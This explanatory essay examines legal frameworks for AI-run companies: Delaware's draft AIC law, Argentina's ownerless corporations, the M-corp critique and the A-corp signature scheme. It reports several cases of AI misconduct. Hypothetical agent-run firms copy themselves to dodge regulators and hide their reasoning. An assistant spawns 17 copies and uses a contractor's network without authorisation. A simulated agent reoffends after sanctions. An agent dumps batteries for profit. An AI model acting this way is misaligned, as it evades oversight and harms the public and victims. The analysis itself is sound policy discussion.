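Another section requires the AIC to reimburse its owner for most liabilities the owner incurs as owner. Taken literally, this might cover the $2,850,000. The AIC would then owe the money back to its owner, and this new liability would require the owner to add more capital. A court would surely find a way to stop this, but the drafters could prevent it by adding one sentence.

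The neighbour may not need to rely on the duty to add capital if the owner itself behaved badly. The draft doesn't protect an owner from liability for its own conduct, so an owner that received a fire inspector's warning and did nothing could be liable in negligence. An owner would also lose its liability protection if it used the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines this phrase broadly enough to cover an owner that didn't know the conduct was illegal but should have.

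### Doubts about the draft

According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The duty to add capital is a good reason to share her doubt. Another is that the fire might happen in California, where a court could apply California law to the neighbour's claim.

If the shield is weak, it's unclear who would want an AIC. An ordinary Delaware LLC has no minimum capital and no general duty to replenish its capital, and its owner can let an agent make the decisions without telling anyone. An AIC would mainly offer waivers of state rules and certainty that the agent can legally act as manager. The businesses that applied would probably be those that needed a waiver or wanted publicity, so the trial might provide little information about the many others that let an agent run an LLC without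 disclosing it.

Jenkins objects to the shield for the opposite reason. He asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The draft also exempts the trial's records from Delaware's public-records law, which Quinn describes as a question of transparency and accountability. The exemption covers every record that a participant gives the regulators, including its reports on how the test is going, and not only the designs that companies have a fair reason to keep secret. Other agencies and a grand jury with a valid subpoena could see these records, but a supplier deciding whether to trade with an AIC could not use them to find out that the same agent had broken three contracts the month before. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports are optional.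 Since the courts can't review the committee's decisions either, the public would have few ways to discover a bad one while it still mattered.

Quinn reported that the bill had not been introduced in Delaware's General Assembly by 19 November 2026. Jenkins expected it to be introduced in 2027. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that the bill has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but he may mean the state committee on AI that proposed the draft. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members in both houses to become law, so there is still time to settle how the shield and the duty to add capital work together.

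### Argentina's companies without shareholders

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a plan in June 2026 that, unlike Delaware's, would not require a company to have an owner. AI agents or robots would operate what he calls non-human corporations, and "human shareholders may participate, but are not required", as quoted by Futurism. The other two parts of the plan are no AI regulation and low corporate taxes.

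Argentina's government has since sent a bill to Congress. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), a non-human corporation could sign contracts and hold assets with no shareholders, but a human would still be liable for its debts. In one respect this is stricter than Delaware's draft, which tries to shield the owner. But it helps creditors only if the human has money, and a company that expected trouble could choose someone with none.

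In a post quoted by PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, one critic called the combination of non-human corporations and deregulation "programmed impunity". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also argued against giving such companies legal status. Presidencia de la Nación, the Argentine president's office, replied that legal personhood is a well-tested tool that gives an organisation its own assets and brings together its legal relationships.

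Like any other company, a company managed by an AI agent can be liable for harm, but this helps a victim only if the company has assets. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing.

### The case against machine corporations

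The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, want to prevent companies managed by AI agents from being created. Their working paper *The Rights Monster*, released on 2 December 2026, argues that granting AI almost any rights would lead to more, until people lost control.

Some people think the company is a shortcut to legal rights for AI. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but a machine corporation, or M-corp, would legally be an ordinary company run by software. Companies have acquired many of a person's rights over the centuries, and an AI agent running one could use them all. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, gives the example of spending money to influence elections.

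Their argument about accountability starts from the fact that nobody can imprison an M-corp. According to Markovic, the worst it can face is a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the fine. Human managers make the same calculation, but they also have to consider that one of them might go to prison. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. When Citigroup's controls failed in London, for example, regulators fined only the company.

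Software is also easy to copy. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps doing business in America and Europe but registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows companies that run on blockchain software. In their scenario, when a regulator pursues one M-corp, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones to hold them. Criminals already hide money in chains of companies, but they have to find people to run those companies, and those people can talk to the police.

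Proving what an M-corp intended could be difficult too. Prosecutors might have to search millions or even billions of documents recording its agent's reasoning, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people can't easily read.

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have a human who is really in charge, whom outsiders can identify and who answers for the company's conduct. They would also register AI agents, link each one to a human supervisor and ban reasoning that people can't read. They admit they haven't worked out how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human.

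Copying would be less of a problem under Delaware's draft than in the Marshall Islands. If the minimum capital were $250,000, a thousand AICs would need at least $250 million in total and a thousand applications to the same committee. The draft also prohibits an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but does not prohibit it from owning an ordinary company that is the member of another AIC.

### Using the company to identify the agent

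Arbel and his co-authors want to use companies to make AI agents more accountable. They begin with a hypothetical crime in which a man asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other firms' models. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

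The law can't punish anyone for what AI agents do until it knows who was behind them. Arbel and colleagues think identifying the human isn't always enough, because a careful user may have no practical way to prevent what an agent does. They want the law to be able to penalise the agent too, whether or not it is conscious, much as the law punishes a shop assistant who attacks a customer and not only the shop.

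One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is owned by humans and run by AI agents. Its owners' names are public, and it can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each of its acts must carry a digital signature, which the agent in charge produces with a secret key. That agent can give others narrower permissions, such as reading network settings or spending up to $100. A bank or supplier only has to check that the signature is valid and covers the transaction.

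An investigator could trace any signed act back through these permissions to the company and its owners. The company couldn't argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, because any act with a valid signature would be the company's own. The supplier whose order the retailer's agent cancelled at 02:12 could easily prove that the cancellation was the retailer's.

A-corps are also meant to give agents a reason to obey the law. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and it would hold these through its A-corp. Damages and fines would leave it with less. An agent in charge would therefore share its key only with agents it trusted to pursue the same goal, and would take care to avoid lawsuits. Some agents would misjudge this, but their companies would lose money and eventually close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents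 with steady goals.

Deterrence depends on agents responding to penalties, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. In one experiment in a simulated society of AI agents, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. Because nearly all the sanctions fell on one agent with an unusual instruction, the experiment doesn't refute the theory that penalties deter agents. It suggests, however, that a fine deters an agent only if losing money interferes with the agent's goal.

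Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability, so owners would normally risk only their investment. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if they gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own, used it for fraud or told it to do something unlawful. Arbel and colleagues are open to making owners fully liable if experience shows this is necessary.

### Dumping batteries for profit

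Suppose the company that collects used batteries finds that dumping them in a quarry would save $500,000 a year. It has a 20% chance of being caught in any year, and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is:

0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000 a year

If only profit matters, dumping is worth $300,000 a year. A legislature could try raising the fine above $2.5 million, but the company has only $400,000. If it pays out its profits every year, even an enormous fine would have an expected cost of $80,000. Even if the company were certain to be caught, dumping would still be profitable in the first year, because it would save $500,000 and lose $400,000.

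Dissolving the company adds a real penalty only if the owner can't open another one. Delaware's committee could refuse the owner's next application because it would know who the owner was, which a regulator dealing with a Marshall Islands company might not.

Under Hoel and Aguirre's rule, a human would control the company, and she might refuse to risk prison for its profits. That works if she knows about the dumping. If the agent arranges it in a few messages among millions, she may never find out, and most serious crimes require knowledge or intent. The rule would be stronger if she also had to take reasonable steps to check, as senior managers at British banks must. The company might instead pay someone $60,000 a year to take the title and ask no questions, leaving $440,000 of the savings.

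If the company were an A-corp, its signed order to the haulier would prove that it had arranged the dumping, and the public register would name its owner. An owner who gave the instruction would have no protection. But if the agent thought of dumping by itself and the owner had no reason to suspect anything, she would normally lose no more than her $400,000. The agent's need for resources wouldn't restrain it either, because dumping brings in $500,000 a year and puts only $400,000 at risk. Competition would strengthen the incentive to dump, since A-corps that dumped their batteries could charge less than those that paid for recycling.

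The A-corp proposal therefore needs something like the duty to add capital in Delaware's draft. If the owner had to cover a $3 million fine in full, the expected cost of dumping would be $600,000 a year, which is more than it saves. She would then have a reason to forbid the agent to dump batteries, restrict which hauliers it could hire and check where the lorries went. Compulsory insurance could do the same for accidents such as the fire, but insurers generally don't cover fines for deliberate crimes.

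None of this works on a company whose owner is beyond the reach of the courts. Arbel and colleagues suggest denying such companies access to American customers and to computing power. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks. The two groups disagree about whether an AI agent should ever manage a company, but both would link every agent to a human a court can find.

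A company that resells stationery is unlikely to cause $400,000 of harm, so its own money may be enough to keep its agent careful. The battery company can cause far more harm than it can pay for, so it should have an owner who must cover the rest. It should also have a human manager until Delaware's drafters make clear that the shield doesn't override the owner's duty.
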